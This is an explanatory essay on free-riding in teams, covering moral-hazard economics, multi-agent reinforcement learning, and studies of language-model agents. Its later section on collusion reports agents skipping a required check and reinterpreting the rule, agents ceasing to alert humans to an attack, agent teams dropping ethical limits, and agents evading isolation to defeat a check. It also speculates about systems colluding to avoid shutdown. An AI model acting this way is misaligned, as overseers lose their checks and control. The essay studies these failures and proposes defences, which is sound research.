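The team of four works at full effort only because its members cannot choose how much to work. If they could choose their hours, they would work too little. Say each hour adds 10 to the prize and the burden of working *h* hours is *h*²/2, so every extra hour is more tiring than the last. The team does best if everyone works 10 hours, because beyond that, more work adds more to the burden than to the prize. But a member who gets only a quarter of what their work adds does best by stopping after 2.5 hours. If everyone does this, each ends up with about 22 after subtracting the burden, instead of 50.

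Dividing the prize differently would not solve this. Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that, in Rasmusen's (1987) wording, no contract that allocates all of a team's output to its members can induce them to choose efficient effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* opens with a short argument for this. A member will choose the efficient effort only if their pay rises by one unit for each extra unit of output. With four members, total pay would have to rise by four units for each extra unit of output, but there is only one unit to hand out.

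Border calls this a fake proof because it covers only smooth sharing rules. A team might prefer a rule with a sudden drop, such as a bonus that everyone loses if output falls below a target, and the full proof covers those rules too. Near the efficient point, a member who causes a small shortfall of 1 unit of output saves about 1 in effort, so their pay must fall by about 1 to deter slacking. Nobody can tell who caused the shortfall, so all four members must lose about 1 each. Total pay then falls by about 4 while output falls by only 1, so about 3 units of output must go to no member.

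The theorem assumes that members can vary their effort smoothly, that others see only the joint result, and that members care only about their own money and effort. The first example doesn't contradict it, because effort there was all or nothing. The theorem also assumes that members are neutral towards risk, whereas Rasmusen's article considers members who dislike risk. Such a team can fine one member at random after a failure and give the money to the rest. The risk of being fined discourages everyone from slacking, and no output is wasted.

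Holmstrom's own remedy is to have an outsider, or principal, run a scheme that does not always pay out the whole output. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of study notes, gives one such rule. If the team reaches its target of 400, the members share it equally. If it falls short, each member's share is cut by the whole shortfall. Suppose one member works nine hours instead of ten, so that output is 390. Each member then receives 90 instead of 100. The slacker is worse off, losing 10 to save 9.5 in effort, but 30 of the output is not paid out.

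The members would rather share that 30 than destroy it, and if they expect to share it, the threat won't deter them. If the 30 goes to an outside owner instead, the owner gains 30 if a member skips an hour, while that member loses only 0.5, so the owner could use a small bribe to get a member to skip it. Still, Holmstrom argues that the need for such schemes gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers an advantage over partnerships, which distribute everything they produce.

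### A full reward and a blurred signal

Training removes the budget problem because the reward is only a number. When one of six agents adds 10 to the score, the program can credit each of them with the full 10. An agent that works then gets 10 − 2 = 8, whatever the size of the team. But the agent has to learn this from experience, and its reward also reflects what its teammates did.

Let the team's score be the sum of *n* contributions that vary independently, each with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the score is *n*σ². The agent's own part of it is

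σ² / (*n*σ²) = 1/*n*

In a team of four, an agent's own behaviour accounts for 25% of the variance in the score, compared with 1% in a team of 100.

Suppose each teammate works half the time, at random. Three teammates then add a standard deviation of about 8.7 to the score, which is less than the 10 the agent can add. With 99 teammates, the standard deviation is about 50, and the agent needs 33 times as many attempts to estimate the value of its own work equally well. That value is even harder to estimate if the teammates tend to work and rest at the same time. If the three teammates always do the same thing, the agent's share of the score's variance falls from 25% to 10%.

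When agents share a reward but each sees only its own surroundings, an agent can be rewarded because a teammate scored out of sight. Training then strengthens whatever the agent happened to be doing, even though it did nothing to earn the reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such rewards "spurious" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*.

### The lazy agent

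Sunehag and colleagues also popularised the term "lazy agent" for a team member that learns to do almost nothing. In one experiment, a central program that chose both agents' actions settled on policies in which only one agent was active. They illustrate the cause with two footballers who receive a shared reward for goals, one of whom becomes a better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

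Shooting carries no penalty in the example, so the weaker player is not holding back to save effort. While it is still clumsy, staying out of the way may even be best for the team. But a player that never shoots never improves, so the team later ends up with one scorer when it could have had two. Raising the reward for goals would not help, because the weaker player's shots would still appear to lower the shared reward.

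### Scoring each agent for its own part

A difference reward tries to recover each agent's contribution from the team's score:

difference reward = team score − team score if the agent had taken a default action

The default action might be standing still, and everyone else's actions stay the same in the calculation. The table shows this calculation for one agent in a team of four where each worker adds 10.

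| Agent's action | Teammates working | Team score | Score if the agent had idled | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 of 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Idles | 3 of 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

An agent trained on the team score alone would get more for idling in the second round than for working in the first. The difference reward is 10 for working and 0 for idling, so working is still better after subtracting its cost of 2. The agent's action doesn't affect the score that the difference reward subtracts, so any change in its action that raises its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. When contributions simply add up, the difference reward removes all the noise from teammates.

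The main weakness of difference rewards is that they require the score of a round that never took place. Sunehag and colleagues note that they can be impractical because calculating them requires knowing the state of the whole system. A round can be rerun with one agent standing still in a simulator, but not in a real rescue or negotiation.

Difference rewards also undervalue backups. Suppose two agents answer an alarm, and one is enough to earn the team 10. If either agent were absent, the team would still score 10, so each gets a difference reward of 0, or −2 after costs. Both may then learn to stay away at the same time, as in the game of chicken. If the job needs both agents, the error is reversed and each gets 10 for a joint result of 10. That does no harm in training, but an employer who paid people this way would have to pay 20 for 10 of output.

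Value decomposition, introduced by Sunehag and colleagues, learns how to split credit among the agents instead of calculating it. Each agent has a network that uses the agent's observations to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. During training, the program adds up the agents' estimates, compares the total with the reward the team receives, and uses the error to adjust every network. If only one agent can see that it is about to deliver an object, only its network can learn to predict the reward, so that agent gradually gets more of the credit. After training, each agent picks the action with its highest estimate, without a central program.

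Value decomposition was tested on seven tasks for two agents. In one task, Fetch, the team got 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back. Although the team always shared the reward, each agent's value estimate came to rise before its own deliveries. Across the tasks, methods with value decomposition did much better than a single central program or separate agents that each learned from the team's reward.

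The method did not always prevent laziness. In a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, laziness persisted when the agents had separate networks. Sharing one network helped because each agent could use what the other learned, and the pair mastered the task once each agent also received a label for its role. In another task, Checkers, shared networks caused problems because one agent received ten times as much reward as the other for the same apple.

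Adding up separate estimates also fails when the value of an action depends on what a teammate does. Suppose two agents score 10 if they lift a box together, lose 12 if only one lifts, and get 0 if neither does. Early in training, each lifts 20% of the time. Lifting then earns an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−12) = −7.6, while not lifting earns 0.2 × (−12) = −2.4. Agents that follow the best additive estimates therefore both leave the box alone, although lifting it together would earn the most. This is the same problem as in the stag hunt, even though the two agents here have exactly the same interests.

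According to *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), value-decomposition methods assume that what is best for each agent is consistent with what is best for all. A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a network that can combine the agents' estimates in more complex ways, but it still requires that the team's value never falls when one agent's estimate rises. The box example violates this requirement because lifting helps if the partner also lifts and hurts if the partner idles.

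In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced counterfactual baselines, which compare an agent's action with its usual behaviour instead of a fixed default action. A central network is trained to predict the team's score from everyone's actions. Suppose three teammates are working, and the agent's current policy is to work 60% of the time. The network predicts 40 if the agent works and 30 if it idles, so the baseline is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36. Working earns 40 − 36 = 4, and idling earns 30 − 36 = −6.

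This avoids rerunning the round, but the credit is only as accurate as the network's predictions. These get harder to learn as the number of combined actions grows, and they are least reliable for actions the agents seldom try. If an agent has almost stopped working, the network has little data on what would happen if it started again.

### Lazy language models

Laziness also appears when two language-model agents take turns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system called ReMA, in which a planner breaks a maths problem into steps and a solver carries them out. Both are the same model with different prompts. Only the final answer earns a reward, and training credits it equally to every turn. The solver often left its message blank or repeated what the planner had written, even though a useless message gives the other agent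 less to work on and so should lower the team's reward.

The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the planner came to dominate and the solver's influence fell almost to zero.

Zhang and colleagues trace free-riding largely to the training formula, which divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn gets 1/2 of the credit in the first and 1/6 in the second, so training reinforces the shorter conversation's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy solver tended to be shorter.

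The formula favours short conversations when the answer is right, but not when it is wrong, because dividing a penalty by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger. The paper argues instead that short conversations also have an advantage when the answer is wrong, because they receive a smaller penalty. Its explanation is therefore most convincing where the model already gets many answers right.

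Removing the division only partly solved the problem. The researchers added a reward for influencing the next message. This is related to the difference reward, with leaving the message out as the default action. They also trained the solver to discard its earlier work and start again, rewarding it when that made a correct answer more likely. The table shows average percentage scores on seven maths tests.

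| Training method | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| ReMA, planner and solver | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Planner and solver with all the remedies | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The team with a lazy solver did slightly worse than one agent alone, but with the remedies it did better. Each remedy's contribution is less certain. On one contest of 30 problems, the smaller model solved 6 with all the remedies and 4 without either the corrected formula or the reward for influence. The reward for influence can also reward mistakes, because a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a good idea can. The reward for the final answer has to correct for that.

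### Reasoning models that keep their tokens

Unlike the solver in ReMA, the models tested in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could gain by not contributing. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pool, each contributed token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent who contributed it. Before each round, agents chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three tokens from another member.

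The prompt set no goal, either selfish or cooperative. The last column shows how often agents free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
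| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four models at the top are conventional, and the others were trained to reason at length before answering. Llama contributed about as much as people did in the experiment on which the game is based, where the average was 18.3. The o1-mini agents gradually stopped contributing, and one wrote that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride", which is correct for the group without sanctions. Here the o1-mini agents behaved as the economics of diluted incentives predicts, but that theory does not explain why the conventional models contributed as much as they did.

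The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from the conventional models in more than their reasoning. Free-riding by o3-mini didn't rise steadily with reasoning effort. It was 7% at low effort, 0% at medium and 30% at high. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. The researchers tested the models between January and March 2025, and newer ones may play differently. The researchers also identified the game as a public goods game in the prompt, so a model could have recalled the textbook answer.

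Sanctions didn't work for the models as they do for people. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. Punishment could also cancel the gains from cooperation. At high effort, o3-mini agents averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Punishments must have caused the loss, because contributions raise the group's total and rewards only move tokens between agents.

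Refusing to share information, as in the company game described earlier, is a different failure, because the agent would have lost nothing by helping. In the public goods game, a contributor gives something up, and a larger personal return on each token would weaken the reason to free-ride.

### What one defector does to a group

One uncooperative member can ruin a group even when the others are willing to restrain themselves. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) placed four agents in simulations where they had to preserve a shared resource, such as a fish stock, for 12 rounds. In each round, the agents talked before deciding how much to take. In some runs, the researchers instructed one agent to follow one of six uncooperative strategies, including open greed, false promises, threats and panic buying. Another model planned the defector's moves and revised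 the plan after every round.

Groups of GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini agents preserved the resource in every run without a defector. When one of the four agents was a defector, the resource lasted an average of 6.0 rounds with GPT-5 mini and 5.2 with GPT-4.1 mini, and the average GPT-4.1 mini agent collected 48 units instead of 120. Defectors that were openly greedy or grabbed resources early destroyed the resource fastest, while a defector that lied took longer. A defector instructed to punish others did the least damage because it attacked only after another agent had taken too much.

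The contrast was much weaker for other models. Llama 3.3 70B groups preserved the resource in only 20% of runs even without a defector, and Mistral 7B groups exhausted it after about one round with or without one. The experiment also provides little evidence of how often agents defect without being told to, because the researchers wrote the defection into the prompt. It measures how fragile a cooperative group is once it includes a defector it cannot expel.

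### People who slacken beside a machine

Social loafing is psychologists' term for people putting less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. Earlier research found more of it when nobody can identify individual contributions, when a partner performs well, and when members duplicate each other's work. All three conditions often hold when a person checks the output of a reliable machine.

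In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half received boards on which an industrial robot seemed to have already marked the defects, though the researchers had staged its inspection. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the task, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

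The students with the robot did not seem to be slacking. They uncovered as much of each image, spent as long on it, and felt just as responsible as the students working alone. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked at the boards without fully processing what they saw, but the experiment did not measure attention directly. The evidence is also fairly thin, since the difference is statistically significant only when testing for a decline and not for an improvement. There was no group with a human partner, so the result could reflect justified trust in a reliable source more than an effect of working in a team.

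Although the students' inattention made the second check less useful, the pair did much better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students found about 3 more, for a total of about 94 if they left its correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 77, or 80%.

A better machine can also make effort less worthwhile. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can accept an AI system's recommendation or make the effort to check the candidate and be certain. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and accepting yields 0.75 on average, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, accepting yields 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong in 15% of cases. The employer gets worse decisions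 with the better system because the recruiter alone bears the effort of checking.

He tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical skill. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and were slightly less accurate than those with the weaker one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear if the experiment were repeated, but is more confident that the differences in time and effort would.

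The better AI was right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who accepted every recommendation would have matched that. They scored roughly ten points lower because they overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. Less effort therefore doesn't always make results worse. The effect depends on whether the person can catch the AI's mistakes.

People may also try less hard because they dislike the new teammate. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reports that replacing a human player with an automated one reduced team performance, trust and individual effort. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024) describes 110 pairs gathering ingredients in a Nintendo game for 12 one-minute rounds. After six rounds, an AI player replaced one member of some pairs. The AI playing alone was better than 97% of the people, and the whole team received a bonus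 for doing well, yet 84% of participants preferred their human teammates.

Teams with a new AI player gathered 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the change, but the gap had closed by the last. Disrupted coordination is a better explanation for this temporary loss than free-riding, because the gap should have lasted if people had left the work to the stronger player. Neighbouring all-human teams also did worse at first, which further supports the coordination explanation. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* adds that people bumped into other players more often, and that highly skilled teams were not harmed. The evidence for reduced motivation and effort is weaker than the evidence for worse coordination because it comes from surveys.

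People may also find it more acceptable to leave work to an AI than to a colleague. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that delegating to a person can strain a relationship, while delegating to an AI has fewer social drawbacks. It also cites studies in which people put in less effort when an AI's predictions were confident.

Other studies suggest that people don't necessarily feel less responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people rated their own responsibility for a moral failure by their team at 47.8 on average when paired with an AI and 40.8 when paired with a person. In *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026), seven groups of four people brainstormed with a chatbot. Some participants left work to it, but most used it to extend their own ideas. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect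 in either direction.

The interface people use to interact with an AI agent can also affect how much they loaf. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three interfaces for group discussions with an agent: Roundtable, Peripheral and Breakout. Participants with strong preferences about the outcome reported less loafing with Roundtable than with the other two, while those with more flexible preferences reported about the same amount with all three.

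## When does a team with a shared goal collude against its overseers?

Stopping free-riding can create a different problem. When everyone on a team works hard for a common score, they also share a reason to resist anything that lowers it, including checks by the people they work for. If a factory owner pays a team only for the products that pass inspection, every member earns more when the inspector misses a fault. Members who work well together are also better able to get faults past the inspector.

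### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the basis for a model he published in 1986, analyses an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as a factory owner, wants good work but can't observe it. An agent, such as a worker, does the work. A supervisor, such as a production engineer, learns something about the agent's effort and reports it to the principal. In Tirole's example, the engineer tests a sample of the worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty, but can understate the number.

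If the owner could see every payment, she could easily get an honest report. She would pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that lying earned him nothing, and pay the worker less when the engineer found more faults. But the worker then gains from a false report and can secretly share that gain with the engineer. Tirole calls such payments hidden transfers and expects most of them to be something other than money.

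Suppose the worker gains 10 if a fault goes unreported, and the owner pays the engineer 4 for reporting it. If the worker offers the engineer 7 for silence, the engineer gets 7 instead of 4 and the worker keeps 3 instead of nothing. Any side payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off. The owner can prevent this by paying more than 10 for a report, because the worker would have to offer more than silence is worth to outbid her. She can pay less if the worker can only bribe with favours that are worth less to the engineer than what the worker gives up. If a favour takes 10 from the worker but is worth only 5 to the engineer, any reward above 5 is enough.

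Harsher penalties for the worker make the engineer's silence more valuable. If the worker gains 20 when a fault goes unreported, the engineer's reward for reporting it must exceed 20. Tirole concludes that the risk of such deals limits how strong an organisation's incentives can be and pushes it towards impersonal rules. In his extreme case, the owner learns about quality only from the engineer, and hidden transfers make hiring an engineer pointless. She can do better if she can tie the engineer's pay to another sign of quality, such as later complaints from customers.

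Tirole cites the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise. Crozier studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, and found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops because they usually took their employees' side.

### Monitors who share the team's score

A monitor who shares the team's score may stay silent about a fault even without a bribe. Suppose five members, including the monitor, divide a score of 50 equally, and reporting a fault lowers the score by 10. Each member's share falls from 10 to 8, so the monitor loses 2 by reporting. A separate bonus of 3 for reporting would make up for that loss, but the other four members together lose 8 and could offer up to that much for silence. The bonus would have to exceed 10 to outweigh both the monitor's own loss and the largest possible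 bribe.

Training can strengthen the conflict. A monitor that gets credit for the full team score loses all 10 points by reporting a fault, rather than 2. This may be why the agents in *Avalon-M1* stopped alerting humans to a simulated cyberattack as they learned to help each other.

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game, devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents built on the same model check each other's work over ten rounds. An agent may accept its partner's answer only after receiving the complete record of how the partner reached it. In the main version, the record is too long to send, so the agents should always reject. But both agents earn 10 points each time either correctly judges whether the other's answer is right. One model's answers were right 87% of the time, so accepting without the record earned 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earned 1.3.

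No agent built on that model, Qwen3.6-27B, broke the rule in the first round, but all had by the sixth. Both agents accepted without the record in 65% of rounds. After receiving feedback that their rejections were wrong, agents often wrote private notes that reinterpreted the rule before they gave in. In Shi and colleagues' runs with ten models, the rate on the same tasks ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, had a rate of 82%.

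The agents did not need to agree on anything to produce what Luo and colleagues call collusion, because each earned more by accepting, whatever the other did. Accepting was also usually correct, and the rule gave the agents no way to approve good work. Still, the check had stopped working, and the agents accepted a wrong answer in about one verdict in ten.

### Cooperation without loyalty

Agents can work well together without serving the people they act for. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several people, called principals, who each delegate their decisions to a machine agent. It distinguishes control, which is how far each agent acts as its own principal wishes, from cooperation, which is how well the agents work together. Both depend on how similar the parties' preferences are and how capable the agents are of acting on them.

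In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but congestion reduces each car's score by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the beach road. Each car scores more on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they learn to take different roads, their average score rises to 4. This improves cooperation between the cars but doesn't help a passenger on the motorway who wanted to see the beach.

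Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, one each for preferences and capabilities at the individual and collective levels, and prove that any of them can vary while the other three stay the same. Evidence that agents coordinate well is therefore not evidence that they are loyal. Loyal agents can also fail to cooperate. The paper constructs games in which every agent serves its principal perfectly, yet the only equilibrium is almost the worst possible outcome for the principals.

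In simulations with small random games, the principals did better as any one measure rose. But the researchers kept the other measures at 0.9 out of 1, so these agents were already fairly loyal. Better cooperation among disloyal agents can harm the principals. If each agent wants the exact opposite of what its principal wants, and equally strongly, every joint gain for the agents is an equal loss for the principals. Organic alignment has the same weakness if the agents don't count their overseers as members of the group.

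### Collusion or diluted responsibility?

A team can also harm outsiders because nobody in it takes responsibility for preventing the harm. Intent would distinguish this from collusion, but *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the usual sense. An easier test is whether the agents gain by defeating a check and act together to do so.

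*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents built on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose aims could lead it into conduct that American regulators had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write a program that recommended news from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views, and one that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

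A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also gave the single agents' work higher ethics ratings, with an average of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work.

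The gap varied by model. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap. The GPT models showed none overall, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams.

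Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and the agents tended to drop any ethical limits the managers had not written into those tasks. Agents that objected by email got no response, and their fellow agents then stopped writing to them. Reviewers were too deferential. In one run, an agent approved a program that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced one itself.

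This behaviour is mostly diluted responsibility. The researchers compare it to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists observe in people, and they describe no secret agreement or exchange of favours. Cutting off the objectors comes closest to collusion, because it removed a check and helped the team finish. But the agents may only have been writing to the colleagues who sent them usable work. The messages don't show what caused the gap. A direct test would give one agent explicit responsibility for the whole result.

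### How likely is collusion among AI systems?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems much more intelligent than people. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It should be hardest among many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, especially if they make one-off decisions and a single defector can expose the rest. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and adds that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way, because diverse, competing critics improve answers.

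How much extra monitors help depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose each of ten monitors would keep quiet about a fault 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all ten keep quiet only about 11% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, all ten keep quiet 80% of the time, the same as a single monitor.

The main argument against Drexler's view is that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if they all preferred the result. They might predict each other's choices so well that they didn't need to communicate. Giving them different objectives may not prevent this, because their interests would rarely be exactly opposed. For example, two systems with incompatible plans for the future could each prefer an even chance of carrying out its own plan to letting people shut it down. Nobody can yet test either view on systems that intelligent.

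Evidence from existing systems suggests that shared models and rewards make collusion easy. The game Luo and colleagues used had most of the conditions Drexler warns about, including two similar agents, repeated rounds and a memory of earlier ones. Shi and colleagues found that limiting this memory reduced collusion, as expected from Drexler's argument. In other experiments, language-model agents cooperated more with partners they believed to be similar and often copied their group's favouritism. Restricting communication may also be harder than it sounds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during an evaluation found a way to communicate and worked together against the check on their work.

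Drexler's argument is persuasive about what designers could build, but many developers build teams from copies of one model and reward them together. Using models from several companies would not be enough to prevent collusion if they still shared the team's reward. In the team of five, a monitor built on a different model would still lose 2 by reporting a fault.

### Rewarding monitors for reporting

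Monitors need a reward that doesn't fall when they report a problem. A fixed wage meets this condition but gives them no reason to refuse a bribe. A large enough payment for each report gives them that reason, but it also tempts them to invent faults. If the owner pays the engineer 11 for a report that costs the worker 10, the two can report a fault that doesn't exist and share a gain of 1. The owner therefore needs both a generous reward and evidence that is hard to forge.

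The worker can also pay the engineer not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose faults occur 20% of the time, and inspecting takes effort that the engineer values at 0.5. With a reward of 11, inspecting earns the engineer an average of 0.2 × 11 − 0.5 = 1.7. An inspection loses the worker an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so both gain if the worker pays the engineer 1.8 to skip it. The reward would have to exceed 12.5 to prevent this deal. If the effort were only 0.1, inspecting would earn 2.1, and a reward of 11 would be enough. This fits the paper's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort.

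An independent second inspector lets the owner offer a smaller reward. Suppose the owner again pays the engineer 4 for reporting a fault, and the second inspector finds 30% of concealed faults. The worker gains nothing from those faults, and the owner fines the engineer 10 for each. On average, silence earns the worker 7 and costs the engineer 3 in fines, so together they gain 4, the same as the engineer would earn by reporting. If the second inspector finds more than 30%, they gain less from silence than the engineer would earn by reporting. But this works only if the worker can't bribe both inspectors.

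Long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which Tirole gives as one reason to use outside consultants and to move civil servants between posts. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) proposes arranging monitors in a chain, so that agents don't monitor each other, and sometimes assigning them secretly at random. Its model leaves out collusion, but an agent can't easily strike a deal in advance with a monitor it can't identify. The paper also suggests that monitors may need incentives strong enough to outweigh the largest possible bribe.

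Developers can reward AI monitors for how they reach their judgements. Luo and colleagues show why penalising an agent for accepting bad work is not enough. If training gives 1 point for a correct judgement and takes away 1 for a wrong one, the extra penalty for accepting a wrong answer has to exceed about 11 when partners are right 87% of the time. It has to exceed 36 when they are right 95% of the time, because better work makes it more tempting to skip the check.

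They therefore trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended on whether the agent had the complete record. Without the record, an agent got 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the answer was right. With it, the agent got 1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a wrong one. Agents also earned a separate reward for solving their own tasks. After training, both agents accepted without the record in 1% of rounds instead of 65%, and they solved about as many tasks as before. A trained agent mostly kept to the rule even when its partner was untrained. The result is strong, but it comes from one game in which a program could check whether the record had arrived, while many real reviews require judgement about whether the evidence is good enough.

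Rewards of this kind would help less in the organisations that Shen and colleagues studied, because an agent working on a narrow task may never see the problem it should report. Managers of such teams would have to write the ethical limits into every task and make at least one agent responsible for the whole result.

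## What happens to cooperation when the challenge ends?

Suppose the two players in the earlier example avert the loss of 5 by contributing together, and the threat then disappears. They are back in the prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. If the players meet only once more, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

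### Repeated play and the last round

The players can keep cooperating if they expect to meet many more times. Suppose each contributes until the other holds back, and then never contributes again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives each round relative to the one before. A player who always contributes gets

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

A player who holds back gets 2 once and 0 from then on. Contributing is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ must be at least (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. For patient players, δ is the probability that another round follows, so they need at least an even chance of meeting again.

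The minimum δ is higher if the players eventually forgive a desertion. If they resume cooperation after two rounds of retaliation, δ must be at least 0.62. A single round of retaliation does not deter desertion at any δ below 1.

A known last round undermines cooperation even among patient players. Nobody can retaliate after round 10 of 10, so both players hold back in that round. But if both will hold back in round 10, neither has anything to lose by holding back in round 9, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. The shared external threat had prevented this by making the game a stag hunt, in which each player does better by contributing if the other does, even in the last round.

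*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to make cooperation worthwhile for language-model agents. It avoids the problem by making the number of rounds random, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Its prisoner's dilemma is the one above with 1 added to every payoff.

### Ten rounds after a threat

*Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that shows what people do when a threat to their group ends. 168 students in Valencia played in groups of four, and each unit a member contributed paid half a unit to each of the four. In one version, the third of groups that earned least over ten rounds had to stop playing and received only a basic income. The surviving groups then played ten more rounds without the threat. The table shows how much of their money the students contributed.

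| What happened after round 10 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 25% |
| Groups learned how they ranked | 42% | 35% |
| The lowest-earning individuals dropped out | 36% | 23% |
| The lowest-earning groups dropped out | 92% | 62% |

The threat led to cooperation only when it applied to the whole group. A threat to individuals gave them no reason to contribute, because contributors earn less than the free-riders in their group and are more likely to drop out.

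Cooperation outlasted the threat only briefly, in a session that took about 90 minutes in total. Contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85% at the start of the second half to 28% at the end, when they no longer differed reliably from those in the other versions. The average of 62% probably also overstates the after-effect, because the least cooperative groups had dropped out. However, the students knew that round 20 was the last, so some of the decline may reflect the approaching end rather than the absence of the threat.

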